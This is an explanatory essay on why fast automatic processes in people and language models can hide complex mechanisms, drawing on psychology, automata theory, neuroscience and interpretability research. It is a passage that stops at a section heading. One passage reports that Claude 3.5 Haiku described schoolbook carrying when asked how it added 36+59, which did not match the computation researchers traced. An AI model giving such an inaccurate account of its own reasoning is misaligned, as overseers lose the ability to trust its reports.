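# Hidden complexity in fast automatic processes: why it makes systems hard to interpret, and why to mention it when the details are unknown

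## What is a fast automatic process, and what is claimed about it?

An automatic process runs quickly and without deliberate steps that anyone can follow, either from outside or by introspection. People rely on such processes to read a word or pick out a friend in a crowd. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, do something similar when they answer a question in a single word with no visible working. In both cases the behaviour looks simple. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much that appearance reveals about what happens inside a person, and AI researchers now face the same question about their programs.

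Recognising a face can take well under half a second. In *Fast and Famous* (2013), participants had to respond only when a famous face appeared. The fastest took 390 milliseconds, and slow participants needed about 165 milliseconds more. When the experimenters imposed a deadline, the best individual time fell to 360 milliseconds. Eye movements can be faster. *Familiar Face Detection in 180ms* (Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gobbini, 2015) found that people reliably looked towards a personally familiar face, and away from a stranger's, within 180 milliseconds, although looking towards a familiar face need not mean knowing whose it is. People who are asked how they recognised someone can usually report little beyond "it looked like her".

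The machine example is addition by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for 36+59 in one word, it answers "95". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it how it got that answer. It described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, which did not match the computation they had traced inside it.

### Automatic and controlled processing

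Much of the psychological vocabulary for automatic processes goes back to Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*. In one of their experiments, four people memorised four consonants at a time and then watched a series of twenty frames, each showing two letters for a fifth of a second. They had to say whether any memorised letter had appeared. The memorised letters always came from one half of the alphabet and the distracting letters from the other. At first the participants caught little more than half of the targets and reported laboriously rehearsing the memorised letters. After 1,500 trials they caught about 90% and were no longer aware of most of the rehearsal.

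Then the experimenters swapped the two halves of the alphabet. Participants performed worse than they had as complete beginners, and they needed about 2,100 trials to get back to 90%, compared with about 900 the first time. Some participants in the series noticed the trained letters jumping out at them from ordinary print, and one would not try to read for an hour or more after a session.

Shiffrin and Schneider concluded that people have two modes of processing. A controlled process needs attention every time it runs, and a person can generally manage only one at a time, but it is easy to set up and change. An automatic process is a learned sequence in long-term memory that the right input nearly always sets off, without needing attention. It usually takes long practice to acquire and, as the swapped alphabet showed, is hard to unlearn.

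They define an automatic process as a sequence, which means it has parts. In their example, a skilled reader looking at a printed word might first process patches of contrast and colour, then lines and angles, then letters, then the word's sound and finally its meaning. They offer this order only as an illustration, and add that each stage may be active for a few milliseconds and vanish before the reader notices it. Hidden computation consists of steps like these, which affect the output but appear in neither the behaviour nor the system's report.

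The psychologist John Bargh later broke automaticity into four characteristics, which Wegner and Bargh restate as a working definition in a 1998 chapter for the *Handbook of Social Psychology*. The person is not aware of the process, did not intend it, and cannot easily control or stop it. The process is also efficient, so it takes little time or mental effort. Wegner and Bargh find some of these characteristics in well-known social psychology experiments. Bystanders in Darley and Latané's studies of emergencies showed a lack of awareness. They knew whether other people were present, but wrongly denied that this had affected their decision to help. Stanley Milgram's participants showed efficiency when they obeyed orders to give electric shocks more or less immediately, with little time to reflect. Wegner and Bargh note that none of these experiments produced behaviour with all four characteristics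 at once.

Face recognition is also automatic in some respects but not others. *The automaticity of face perception is influenced by familiarity* (2017) reviews experiments in which people sort printed names while a face appears as a distraction. A face that doesn't match the name affects their performance, so they must be identifying it even though the task gives them no reason to. Yet other studies in the same review found that the brain's response to a face depends on whether the person attends to it. According to *Attentional sensitization of unconscious visual processing* (2012), such findings are common enough to cast doubt on whether many processes fully meet the classical criteria. Moors (2016) argues in *Automaticity* that theorists disagree about which characteristics count and that most of the characteristics come in degrees, so anyone who calls a process automatic should say in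 what respect and compared with what.

"System 1", the popular name for fast, intuitive thinking, has the same problem. Keith Stanovich introduced the term in 1999 as a neutral label for a cluster of properties that many theories shared, and has since dropped it. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, say the term ought to be plural because it covers a set of different systems in the brain, including specialised modules, habits, and skills that practice has made automatic. They define these processes as ones that run on their own and do not require working memory, the small store in which people hold what they are currently thinking about. Speed is typical of these processes but does not define them, and Evans and Stanovich list the belief that fast processing must be intuitive among the fallacies of the field.

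Bargh goes further in *The Insidious Number Two* (Melnikoff and Bargh, 2018), which argues that nobody has shown the four characteristics to go together and that psychologists should abandon the two-type scheme. Critics, including Evans and Stanovich, reply that a two-type theory needs only one feature to separate the types. Melnikoff and Bargh answer that a feature predicts nothing if it correlates with nothing else. The dispute is unresolved, but neither side thinks that speed alone identifies the kind of process, and attributing a behavior to "System 1" does not specify the mechanism that produced it.

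### Inside a language model

Bargh wrote his list for people, and half of it has no clear counterpart in a machine. It is hard to say what it would mean for a language model to intend to add two numbers, or to try to stop. But a process in a model can also be fast and have no steps that anyone can follow. Understanding why the steps are so hard to follow requires some knowledge of how the models work.

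A neural network is a program made of many small numerical units, often called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result. Programmers train the network on large amounts of data instead of writing its rules themselves. Training adjusts the connections between units to improve the outputs. Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* says the strategies learned in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

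The units are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers. Current language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and layers that process the information at each position.

A token is a word, part of a word, or a symbol that the model reads or writes as one unit. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it yields one token. To write a sentence, the model runs repeatedly, each time with the token it just produced added to the input.

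Written chain of thought is text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Later forward passes take the text produced by earlier ones as input, so some of the work is in words a person can read. When a model gives only a one-word answer, any work behind it happens inside the network and leaves no such record.

Most single neurons in a model respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look instead for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something a person can name, such as "the sum ends in 5". To find them, Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute network with 30 million features to imitate parts of the original model.

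An attribution graph shows which features influenced other features and the output on one particular input. *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, derives these graphs from the substitute network, so each graph is only a hypothesis about the original network. Where the substitute fails to reproduce the original's activity, the graph contains an error node, which nobody can interpret.

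Researchers test the hypothesis with an intervention, in which they change something inside the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. In one case that Lindsey and colleagues describe, the model read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and suggested asking her about visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the question didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder disorder. The intermediate diagnosis had evidently helped to produce the original answer. The researchers stress that their diagram is a partial account, with many other medical features active at the same time.

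### Three things that "simple" can describe

When people call recognising a face or adding two numbers simple, they may be referring to the behaviour, the rule or the mechanism. The behaviour is what an observer sees or hears, such as a name spoken aloud or "95" on a screen. The rule is the relation between inputs and outputs, regardless of what carries it out. The mechanism is the parts inside the system and how they interact to produce the behaviour.

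Psychologists make similar distinctions. In *Two of What?*, Gawronski, Sherman and Trope (2014) separate studying which inputs lead to which outputs, and under what conditions, from studying the algorithm in between. Moors distinguishes an observable level, where a process is just a passage from input to output, from hidden levels, where it breaks down into smaller and smaller subprocesses until they correspond to events in the brain.

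Recognising a face and adding two numbers are alike in behaviour, but their rules are very different. The rule for addition fits on one line. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for which patterns of light are a picture of a given person, because the pattern changes with the angle, the lighting, and the person's haircut and age. A complicated mechanism for recognising faces is therefore unsurprising. Addition is easier to misjudge, because an observer can easily assume that a simple rule means a simple mechanism. The mechanism might be the procedure taught in school, a lookup table, or something unfamiliar. A lookup table is a stored list that pairs each input with its output. For adding two whole numbers from 0 to 99, it would need 10,000 entries and no arithmetic.

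Moors also distinguishes two kinds of complexity in a mechanism. Vertical complexity is the number of steps that must happen in sequence, and horizontal complexity is the number of pieces of information that must be combined at one moment. A lookup table can be enormous and still take a single step. The classic psychological model of face recognition, by Vicki Bruce and Andrew Young, has vertical complexity. *Brain Signals of Face Processing as Revealed by Event-Related Potentials* (2015) summarises its steps as visual analysis, then a match with the stored appearance of a known face, then access to facts about the person, and finally access to the name.

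We can't infer the number of steps in recognising a face from the number of brain regions that respond to faces. *The Hierarchical Brain Network for Face Recognition* (2013) describes three core regions that respond more to faces than to other objects, along with several outlying ones, and *Effects of Closed Mouth vs. Exposed Teeth on Facial Expression Processing* (2025) cites 25 in total. But one of the three core regions deals with gaze, expression and lip movements, which a person doesn't need to analyse to put a name to a face.

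### The two claims

Two claims about fast automatic processes are easy to run together. The first concerns what such processes can be like, and what an observer can learn about them from outside. In premise form it runs:

1. A mechanism with many hidden steps can produce behaviour that looks as though it took one easy step.
2. A simpler mechanism could sometimes produce the same behaviour, and neither the behaviour nor the system's own account of it need show which mechanism is at work.
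3. Therefore an explanation that someone draws from the behaviour may be wrong about the mechanism, or may leave much of it out.

The word "may" in the conclusion leaves open the possibility that a given fast response comes from a simple lookup table, and that the obvious explanation is right.

The second claim concerns what a person who explains such a process ought to say:

4. In the case at hand, there is good evidence that a complex hidden mechanism contributes to the behaviour, though nobody knows its details.
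5. An explanation should mention whatever contributes substantially to the behaviour, if silence about it would mislead the audience.
6. Silence about this mechanism would mislead them, for example by suggesting that the behaviour took one easy step.
7. Therefore the explanation should mention the mechanism, even though its details are unknown.

Statement 7 does not follow from statement 3. Statement 3 is only that an explanation might be missing something, which is true of almost every explanation. A duty to mention a hidden mechanism also requires evidence that one is present in the particular case (premise 4) and a standard for what an explanation should include for its audience (premise 5). Someone could accept the whole first argument and still reject either premise. An accountant who only wants to know how often a model gets its sums wrong needs an error rate, and may not be misled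 at all if the mechanism goes unmentioned. Others object that calling a process complex explains nothing, so mentioning the complexity adds words without adding understanding.

The qualifications in premise 5 are also necessary. A hidden mechanism is worth mentioning only if it helps determine the answer and the audience would otherwise believe something false about how the answer was produced. Recognition depends on the brain's blood supply, and a language model's answers depend on a data centre's power supply, but nobody thinks an explanation is defective for leaving these out.

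## What does behaviour reveal about the process that produces it?

A system's behaviour rules out some mechanisms but is consistent with others. How many remain possible depends on what an observer already knows about the system, above all how big it could be. The mathematician Edward Moore worked this out for simple machines in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines" (1956). He imagined an experimenter who can feed inputs into a box and record its outputs, but cannot look inside.

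Moore's boxes contain sequential machines, which are always in one of a finite number of states. The current state determines the output that the experimenter sees, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state. Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given exactly the same results but would behave differently in some further experiment. This is true even if the experimenter has many copies of the machine, each starting afresh.

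A lamp with one button shows why. At each step somebody either presses the button or waits. Here are three machines that could be inside the lamp, each of which starts in the state numbered 0:

| Machine | State | Light | Next state after a press | Next state after a wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A0 | off | A1 | A0 |
| A | A1 | on | A0 | A1 |
| B | B0 | off | B1 | B0 |
| B | B1 | on | B2 | B1 |
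| B | B2 | off | B3 | B2 |
| B | B3 | on | B3 | B3 |
| C | C0 | off | C1 | C0 |
| C | C1 | on | C2 | C1 |
| C | C2 | off | C3 | C2 |
| C | C3 | on | C0 | C3 |

Machine A is an ordinary switch, while Machine B counts presses and jams after the third. There are 14 sequences of one, two or three inputs, and A and B behave identically on all of them. They would also behave identically over a thousand inputs if only three were presses. They differ at the fourth press, which turns A's light off but leaves B's on.

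An experimenter who has tried four presses can rule out B, but not a five-state version that jams after the fourth press. A fifth press would rule out that version but not a six-state one that jams after the fifth, and so on. The same problem arises with any machine, because a copy with an added counter could behave identically until the experiment ends, then reverse its output one step later.

Machine C is the same as B except for one entry, which returns it to the start on the fourth press instead of jamming it. Although C has twice as many states as A, the two give the same output for every possible sequence of inputs. A longer experiment would have distinguished A from B, but no experiment, however long, can distinguish A from C by their behaviour. The experimenter would have to open the lamp to learn which of the two it contains.

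The first problem is much easier if the experimenter knows a limit on the number of states. If two machines with m and n states ever behave differently, some sequence of at most m + n − 2 inputs will reveal the difference. For A and B, that maximum is four, and the four presses reach it. If an experimenter knows that the lamp has at most four states and can restart it at will, trying all 64 possible sequences of six inputs is enough to predict its response to any sequence, but not to tell whether it contains A or C.

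### One rhythm from many circuits

Biologists face a version of this problem with real nervous systems. Lobsters and crabs have a small cluster of neurons that drives the stomach muscles. Part of this cluster produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three kinds of neuron fire bursts one after another in a fixed order. Biologists know this circuit's wiring well, which makes it good for studying how precisely the connection strengths must be set to produce the rhythm.

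Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) answered this question in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* by simulating every combination of settings in a computer model with three neurons and seven connections, or synapses. Four of the synapses could take any of five strengths and the other three any of six, from no connection to one strong enough to hold the receiving neuron in one state for as long as the signal lasted. Two of the neurons had five versions each and the third had six, and the versions differed in how they fired when isolated from the other neurons. That makes 135,000 combinations of synapses and 150 combinations of neurons, or 20,250,000 circuits.

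About a fifth of the circuits, 4,047,375, produced bursts in the right order. For a stricter test, the researchers took 15 measurements from recordings of 99 lobsters, including the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts. A simulated rhythm passed if all 15 measurements fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. Only 452,516 circuits passed, or 2.2% of the total.

So the rhythm ruled out nearly 98% of the circuits but still left more than 450,000. All 150 combinations of neurons appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses covered their full range of strengths. In one pair of circuits with very similar rhythms, every synapse strength and neuronal property that the researchers plotted differed at least threefold. The researchers also picked out circuits that came within 10% of one chosen rhythm on all 15 measurements. They found 633 for a medium-paced rhythm,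 534 for a fast one and 207 for a slow one. Even among these, most synapses varied over their whole range.

The rhythm did reveal some things about the circuit. The synapse from the second neuron in the sequence to the third was almost always weak. Its strength exceeded 3 nanosiemens (a unit of how easily current flows) in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed, although the model allowed up to 100. This synapse is also weak in real animals. The speed of the rhythm also narrowed down which version of the first neuron, the pacemaker, was in the circuit. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 follow-up with a modified model, found that the rhythm was more robust to changes in the synapses than to changes in the neurons' own electrical properties.

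All 20 million circuits share one wiring diagram, so the study shows that very different settings can produce the same behaviour, but not that very different procedures can, as schoolbook addition and a lookup table do. The model is also simplified, and Prinz and colleagues call it semi-realistic, but measurements from living animals are consistent with its result. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports that many of the properties that matter to this circuit vary two- to sixfold between animals.

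She also describes how to expose some of the differences. Crabs cope well with large changes in temperature and acidity, but under extreme conditions the rhythm crashes, and the animals then differ in ways that reflect the differences between their circuits. A gentler method is to inject current into a neuron and measure how the timing of the rhythm shifts. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (2022) reports that this can reveal the strength of individual connections. In Moore's terms, both methods amount to trying longer sequences of inputs, which distinguishes circuits that are like lamps A and B but not any that are like A and C.

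### The ant and the toy vehicles

It would be easy to conclude that observers should always suspect more complexity than they can see. But people make the opposite mistake too.

Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence, gave the best-known example in *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of his book *The Sciences of the Artificial*. An ant walking home across a beach climbs a small dune at an angle, goes round a pebble, stops, and sets off again. Simon draws the path and imagines showing it to a friend without a label. The friend might take it for the track of an expert skier, a boat tacking between islands, or a student's search for a proof in geometry. The path is irregular and hard to describe, but the irregularity comes from the beach. The ant has a rough sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it reaches it.

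Simon suggests that a machine with a few rules, such as "if the slope is steep, climb it at an angle", would leave much the same track as an ant. He calls this an empirical hypothesis, to be tested by checking whether such rules account for what ants do. He grants that ants are "demonstrably complex" at the level of cells and molecules, but argues that this complexity may have little bearing on the path.

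He goes on to say the same of human beings, whose thinking he believes to be quite simple apart from the complexity of what they think about. This requires him to treat a person's memory as part of the environment, so everything someone knows about their friends' faces would count as environment, like the ant's beach. That is a legitimate choice, but whether a mechanism turns out to be simple depends on it. Anyone who asks how people recognise faces wants to know, among other things, how that stored knowledge is organised and how people find the right part of it in a fraction of a second. Simon's boundary would put much of the answer outside the person.

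The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar point with imaginary machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One is a cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. Each sensor drives the motor on its own side, which runs faster in brighter light. If a lamp is off to the right, the right wheel speeds up and the cart turns left, away from the lamp. It slows down in darker places, so it spends most of its time there. Braitenberg calls this behaviour fear. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel instead, the cart turns towards the lamp and accelerates into it, which he calls aggression. The two carts differ only in which wheel each sensor drives, but someone who saw only their movements might look for a mechanism that recognises threats.

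Braitenberg thought this mistake was typical. He argued that nobody can work out exactly what is inside such a machine without opening it, because many mechanisms produce the same behaviour, and that people who try "tend to over estimate its complexity". Swarthmore's *Cogs1 Spring 2007* (2007), a set of instructions for a college lab class, has students test this psychological claim by building vehicles and asking three people to watch them.

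Even if he was right that people overestimate the mechanism inside the carts, they may well underestimate the mechanism behind a one-word answer to a sum. The carts move in a way that looks purposeful, so an observer can easily imagine a mind behind the movement, but a one-word answer doesn't have that effect. How complicated a behaviour looks is poor evidence of how complicated its mechanism is.

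### Too many sums to store

Behaviour can still settle some questions about mechanism, such as whether a language model calculates sums or remembers them, if there is a known limit on the system. But a model could easily store all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so getting every one right doesn't show which it is doing.

If each number being added can have up to ten digits, there are 10 billion possible numbers and 10^20 ordered pairs. (Counting 3+5 and 5+3 as one entry only halves this.) A network with ten trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, has 1.6 × 10^14 bits in total. That is one bit for every 625,000 pairs, even if it stores nothing about language. Training could not have supplied all the answers either, because going through every pair once at a billion sums a second would take more than 3,000 years.

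A fairly small test is therefore enough to rule out a pure lookup table. A table of ten trillion sums would cover one pair in ten million. If a tester draws 1,000 pairs at random, the odds are about 10,000 to 1 against the table containing even one of them. A system that gets most of the 1,000 right without a calculator must be working the answers out. The pairs must be random because the sums people tend to think of, with round numbers or repeated digits, are also the most likely to appear in training data.

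The test can also rule out some ways of calculating. A system that added each column of digits correctly but never carried would get a random ten-digit sum right only when no column came to ten or more, which happens about one time in 400. Reliable success therefore means the system handles carrying somehow.

Passing an addition test doesn't show how a system calculates. The method taught in school uses a table of 200 cases, which gives the sum of any two digits with or without a carry. A pupil looks up one case for each column, for up to ten columns. Another system might add two columns at a time, using a table of 20,000 cases up to five times. Both calculate, in the sense that they build each answer from parts and use the same few parts for a vast number of sums, and both would get full marks. If they made occasional mistakes, those might show which method each used.

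This argument succeeds where Moore's experimenter fails because it starts from a limit on what the box can hold. A limit on time can support a similar argument, since it restricts how many steps can happen one after another. But neither argument helps much with Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to 36+59. A table covering sums of that size would fit in the model, and Lindsey and colleagues had to look inside it to find features for parts of the calculation.

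### What a capable agent must contain

Simon's ant and Braitenberg's carts act without an internal picture of their surroundings. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that all intelligent behaviour could arise in this way, from direct interaction with a world that serves as its own best model. However, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that, under certain conditions, any agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals) must contain a predictive model of its environment if it is good enough at a wide enough range of goals.

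They define a world model narrowly, as a set of estimates of how likely each next state of the environment is, given the current state and the agent's action. Other researchers use the term more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it now also covers video generators and learned simulators, among other things.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. The agent must see the whole state at every step and have at least two actions to choose from. It must also be deterministic, meaning that it always makes the same choice when it has the same goal and the same history.

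The other assumption is that the agent is competent. A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

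Given all this, anyone who can see which actions the agent would choose for which goals can estimate the probability P of any transition from one state to another. The error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with a probability of 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.1 that can manage goals of depth 50 gives an estimate within about 0.11 of the truth. At depth 1,000, the estimate is within about 0.024, so an agent that succeeds at longer goals must contain a more accurate model. But for an event with a probability of 0.01, the error at depth 50 can be as large as about 0.02, twice the probability itself, so a capable agent might contain almost no information about how likely a rare event is.

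The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, and each push opens it with a probability the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter gives the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times, returning to the closed door after each attempt, and having it open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action, say by turning left for "at most r" or right for "more than r".

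If r is 0, a competent robot turns right, because the door will almost certainly open at least once. If r is 10, it turns left, because the door can't open more than ten times in ten attempts. Somewhere in between, it switches from right to left. If the true probability is 0.7, then "more than 6" has a 65% chance of coming true, so a perfect robot turns right when r is 6. "At most 7" has a 62% chance, so it turns left when r is 7. The experimenter can work out from that switch alone, without watching the door, that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes, the range would be about one percentage point wide. An imperfect robot may switch a little early or late, which is why the error depends on δ.

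Richens and colleagues also show that this result doesn't extend to agents whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their first action. Such an agent can be perfect at its task while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. To open the door on the next step, it needs to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that is. Putting a name to a face or answering a two-digit sum also takes only one step, so the theorem gives no reason to think that a world model lies behind either.

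The competence assumption looks demanding, since a real agent may do well at most goals and fail completely at a few. The researchers tested how much this matters by training agents on longer and longer records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing useful about them. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals, at about the rate the formula predicts. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small.

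*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's other assumptions by extending it to agents that choose partly at random and to environments that they can see only in part. An agent that chooses partly at random still needs a model, although its choices give a less accurate estimate of that model, and δ must be below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

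The good regulator theorem, a much-cited 1970 result by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, is often summed up as the claim that anything that controls a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it proves much less. Under its assumptions, a successful controller has to be deterministic, and one that did the same thing in every state would count as a "model". Their own theorem uses a stricter sense of "contain", in which the experimenter must be able to recover actual probabilities good enough to simulate the environment.

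However, the researchers are explicit that they prove only that the model exists in the agent's policy, which is the complete set of its choices, and not that the agent uses it to plan. The probabilities they recover are the environment's true ones, which may differ from the agent's own estimates. A huge lookup table that listed a good action for every goal and history would contain a world model in this sense, as would an agent that imagined the future and compared its options. The probability that the door opens would be only implicit in the table, in the point at which the listed action changes from right to left.

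## Does a fast process have to be a simple one?

A fast process has time for only a limited number of steps in a row, but its speed doesn't limit how many steps can happen at once. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard applied this point to the brain in 1982, and Feldman, Fanty and colleagues restate the argument in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (1987). People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If each step takes 5 milliseconds, half a second allows 100 steps in a row. People can look towards a familiar face in 180 milliseconds, which at that rate allows 36 steps, including some needed to move the eyes.

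The best AI programs of the 1980s needed millions of steps for such tasks and were much less general than people. Feldman and colleagues concluded that the brain must do many operations in parallel. A million operations would fit into 100 rounds of 10,000, as long as no operation depends on the result of another in the same round.

Some tasks can be finished much faster by doing many steps at once. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, however people organise the work. Someone working alone does them one after another. But 512 people could each add one pair, then 256 people could each add a pair of those results, and so on, reaching the total after ten rounds.

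A task can also look more sequential than it is. Imagine 1,024 numbered boxes, each holding a slip with the number of another box. The task is to start at box 1, go to the box named on its slip, and continue this way for 1,024 moves. A person working alone has to open the boxes one at a time, but with a helper at every box, finding the final box takes only eleven rounds. In the first round, each helper reads the slip in their own box. In the second, each asks the helper at the box named on their slip what that helper's slip says, and so learns which box is two moves ahead. Each later round doubles the distance in the same way, reaching 1,024 moves in the eleventh. Counting the steps in the obvious method therefore doesn't show how many steps a mechanism needs.

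Feldman used the 100-step limit to argue for connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units, and against the "classical" view that thinking manipulates symbols as a conventional program does. Chater and Oaksford quote a reply from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, two defenders of the classical view, that the limit rules out only the "absurd" idea that the brain runs its programs in the same way as an electronic computer. A program that manipulates symbols could do many things at once, and thousands of neurons might work together on one of its steps. The reply seems right, because the limit applies to how many times one neuron can wait for another, not to what the neurons are doing.

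Parallel processing also has limits. Feldman and colleagues point out that each eye sends the brain more than a million separate signals. A system with one unit for every possible line between two points in the image would need about 500 billion units, and the brain has only about 100 billion neurons. Within such limits, though, a few rounds of processing can involve a lot of interaction. In their model of reading, each meaning of each word has its own unit, which strengthens compatible meanings and weakens incompatible ones. For "Bob threw a ball", the network settles on "propelled" for "threw" and "sphere" for "ball". If the sentence continues "for charity", the "dance" meaning of "ball" gets stronger and "sphere" gets weaker, which in turn weakens "propelled". The model shows that this kind of mechanism is fast enough, but not that readers use it.

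### A reflex that takes account of two joints

Reflexes are faster than naming a picture, and people often think of them as the simplest thing the nervous system does. When something knocks a person's arm, the muscles respond in three overlapping phases, which Kurtzer (2015) reviews in *Long-latency reflexes account for limb biomechanics through several supraspinal pathways*. The short-latency reflex comes 20 to 45 milliseconds after the knock and involves only the spinal cord. The long-latency reflex comes at about 50 to 100 milliseconds and also involves the brain. Voluntary reactions take at least 100 milliseconds to start.

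The short-latency reflex is simple in one sense, because a muscle responds only if something stretches it. In 2008 Isaac Kurtzer, Andrew Pruszynski and Stephen Scott tested whether the long-latency reflex works the same way. Their experiment relied on the connection between the upper arm and forearm, through which a force on one joint also moves the other. Bending the shoulder forwards tends to straighten the elbow, and forcing the elbow straight tends to bend the shoulder. A shoulder muscle can therefore stretch by the same amount whether the force is on the shoulder or the elbow.

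The researchers used a robot that could apply a turning force, or torque, to the shoulder, the elbow, or both. They first compared a torque on the shoulder with a torque on the elbow, choosing the strengths so that the shoulder moved by the same amount each time. The short-latency reflex in the shoulder muscle was identical in both cases, but the long-latency reflex was larger when the torque was on the shoulder.

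Then they applied torques to both joints at once, in proportions that made only the elbow move at first. The shoulder muscle did not stretch and showed no short-latency reflex. But about 50 milliseconds after the push, its activity rose if the elbow was bending and fell if the elbow was straightening. Both responses were correct for resisting the torque on the shoulder, even though the shoulder had not moved. Later experiments found the same pattern when people were already moving their arms, in adults aged 20 to 70, and with pushes so small that they moved the arm little more than it moves naturally.

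At 5 milliseconds a step, 50 milliseconds allows about ten steps, and the signals spend part of that time travelling. That may be more than enough. At the moment the arm starts to move, the physics of two connected segments gives

torque on shoulder = a × (acceleration of shoulder) + b × (acceleration of elbow)

where a and b depend on the arm's weight and shape and on the angle of the elbow. Suppose that a is 3 and b is 1, and count bending as positive. A push on the shoulder might accelerate the shoulder by 1 and the elbow by −1, so the sum is 3 − 1 = 2. A push on the elbow might accelerate the shoulder by 1 and the elbow by −3, so the sum is 3 − 3 = 0, which is correct because nothing pushed the shoulder. If only the elbow bends, by 1, the sum is 1, which reveals a torque on a shoulder that is not moving. Two multiplications, done at the same time, and one addition are enough to produce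 the pattern that the researchers found.

A fixed sum like this would be right for only one posture and one load, because a and b change when the elbow bends or the person picks something up. Maeda, Gribble and Pruszynski (2020), in *Learning New Feedforward Motor Commands Based on Feedback Responses*, found that long-latency reflexes can adapt when researchers alter the mechanics of the arm, so something must adjust the weights. Kurtzer calls the ability "knowledge of limb dynamics", but he uses that phrase for many possible mechanisms, from models that predict the arm's movement to collections of simple tuned responses. The experiment shows that signals from both joints affect the reflex, but not how the nervous system combines them.

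Several circuits contribute to the long-latency reflex. Pruszynski (2014), in *Primary motor cortex and fast feedback responses to mechanical perturbations*, argues that the reflex resembles voluntary control because both use a pathway through the primary motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement. The reflex is also only partly automatic. It occurs even when people try to let their arm give way, but it is larger when they try to resist.

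Simple mechanisms can produce some of the arm's recovery from a push. *Predicting Perturbed Human Arm Movements in a Neuro-Musculoskeletal Model* reports that a simulated arm with realistic muscles and simple feedback could reproduce the immediate response. The paper notes that real long-latency reflexes are better tuned than the model's. Still, someone who watched only the first moments of the movement could easily attribute to the nervous system what the muscles do by themselves.

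### Catching a ball

People can also avoid a calculation altogether. A fielder trying to catch a high ball can use a method that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has popularised as the gaze heuristic. When the ball is already high in the air, the fielder looks at it and runs at whatever speed keeps the angle of their gaze constant. This is much simpler than predicting where the ball will land, which would require its speed, its direction, and some allowance for wind and air resistance.

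The method works because the tangent of the angle is the ball's height above the fielder's eyes divided by its horizontal distance from the fielder. If the angle stays constant while the height falls to zero, the distance must also fall to zero, so the fielder meets the ball without ever needing to know where that will happen.

For a ball that is still rising, the physicist Seville Chapman described a related rule in 1968. Suppose that someone hits a ball with a vertical speed of 20 metres per second and a horizontal speed of 15. Ignoring air resistance, and rounding gravity to 10 metres per second squared, it lands 60 metres away after four seconds. Fielders standing still at three distances would see the tangent of the angle change like this:

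| Seconds after the hit | Fielder at 50 m | Fielder at 60 m | Fielder at 70 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

For a fielder in the right place, the tangent rises by a third every second. The rise speeds up for a fielder who is too close and slows down for one who is too far back, so the fielder can run backwards in the first case and forwards in the second.

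Both rules need very little arithmetic, but the fielder has to estimate the angle they start from. The visual system must pick out a small ball against the sky or a crowd and track it while the fielder's head bobs. It must separate the ball's movement from the movement of the eyes, head and body, and judge the angle relative to the ground. Then the fielder has to turn a change in the angle into a change of pace while keeping their balance. Either rule replaces calculating the trajectory but none of this other work. As with Simon's ant, the mechanism looks simple or complicated depending on where the observer draws its boundary.

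A fielder with four seconds can also set off in roughly the right direction and correct their speed many times on the way, so each correction can be crude. A long-latency reflex has to push in the right direction within a tenth of a second. Having less time can require a more sophisticated response, because there is less opportunity to try something and adjust.

### How deep one forward pass can go

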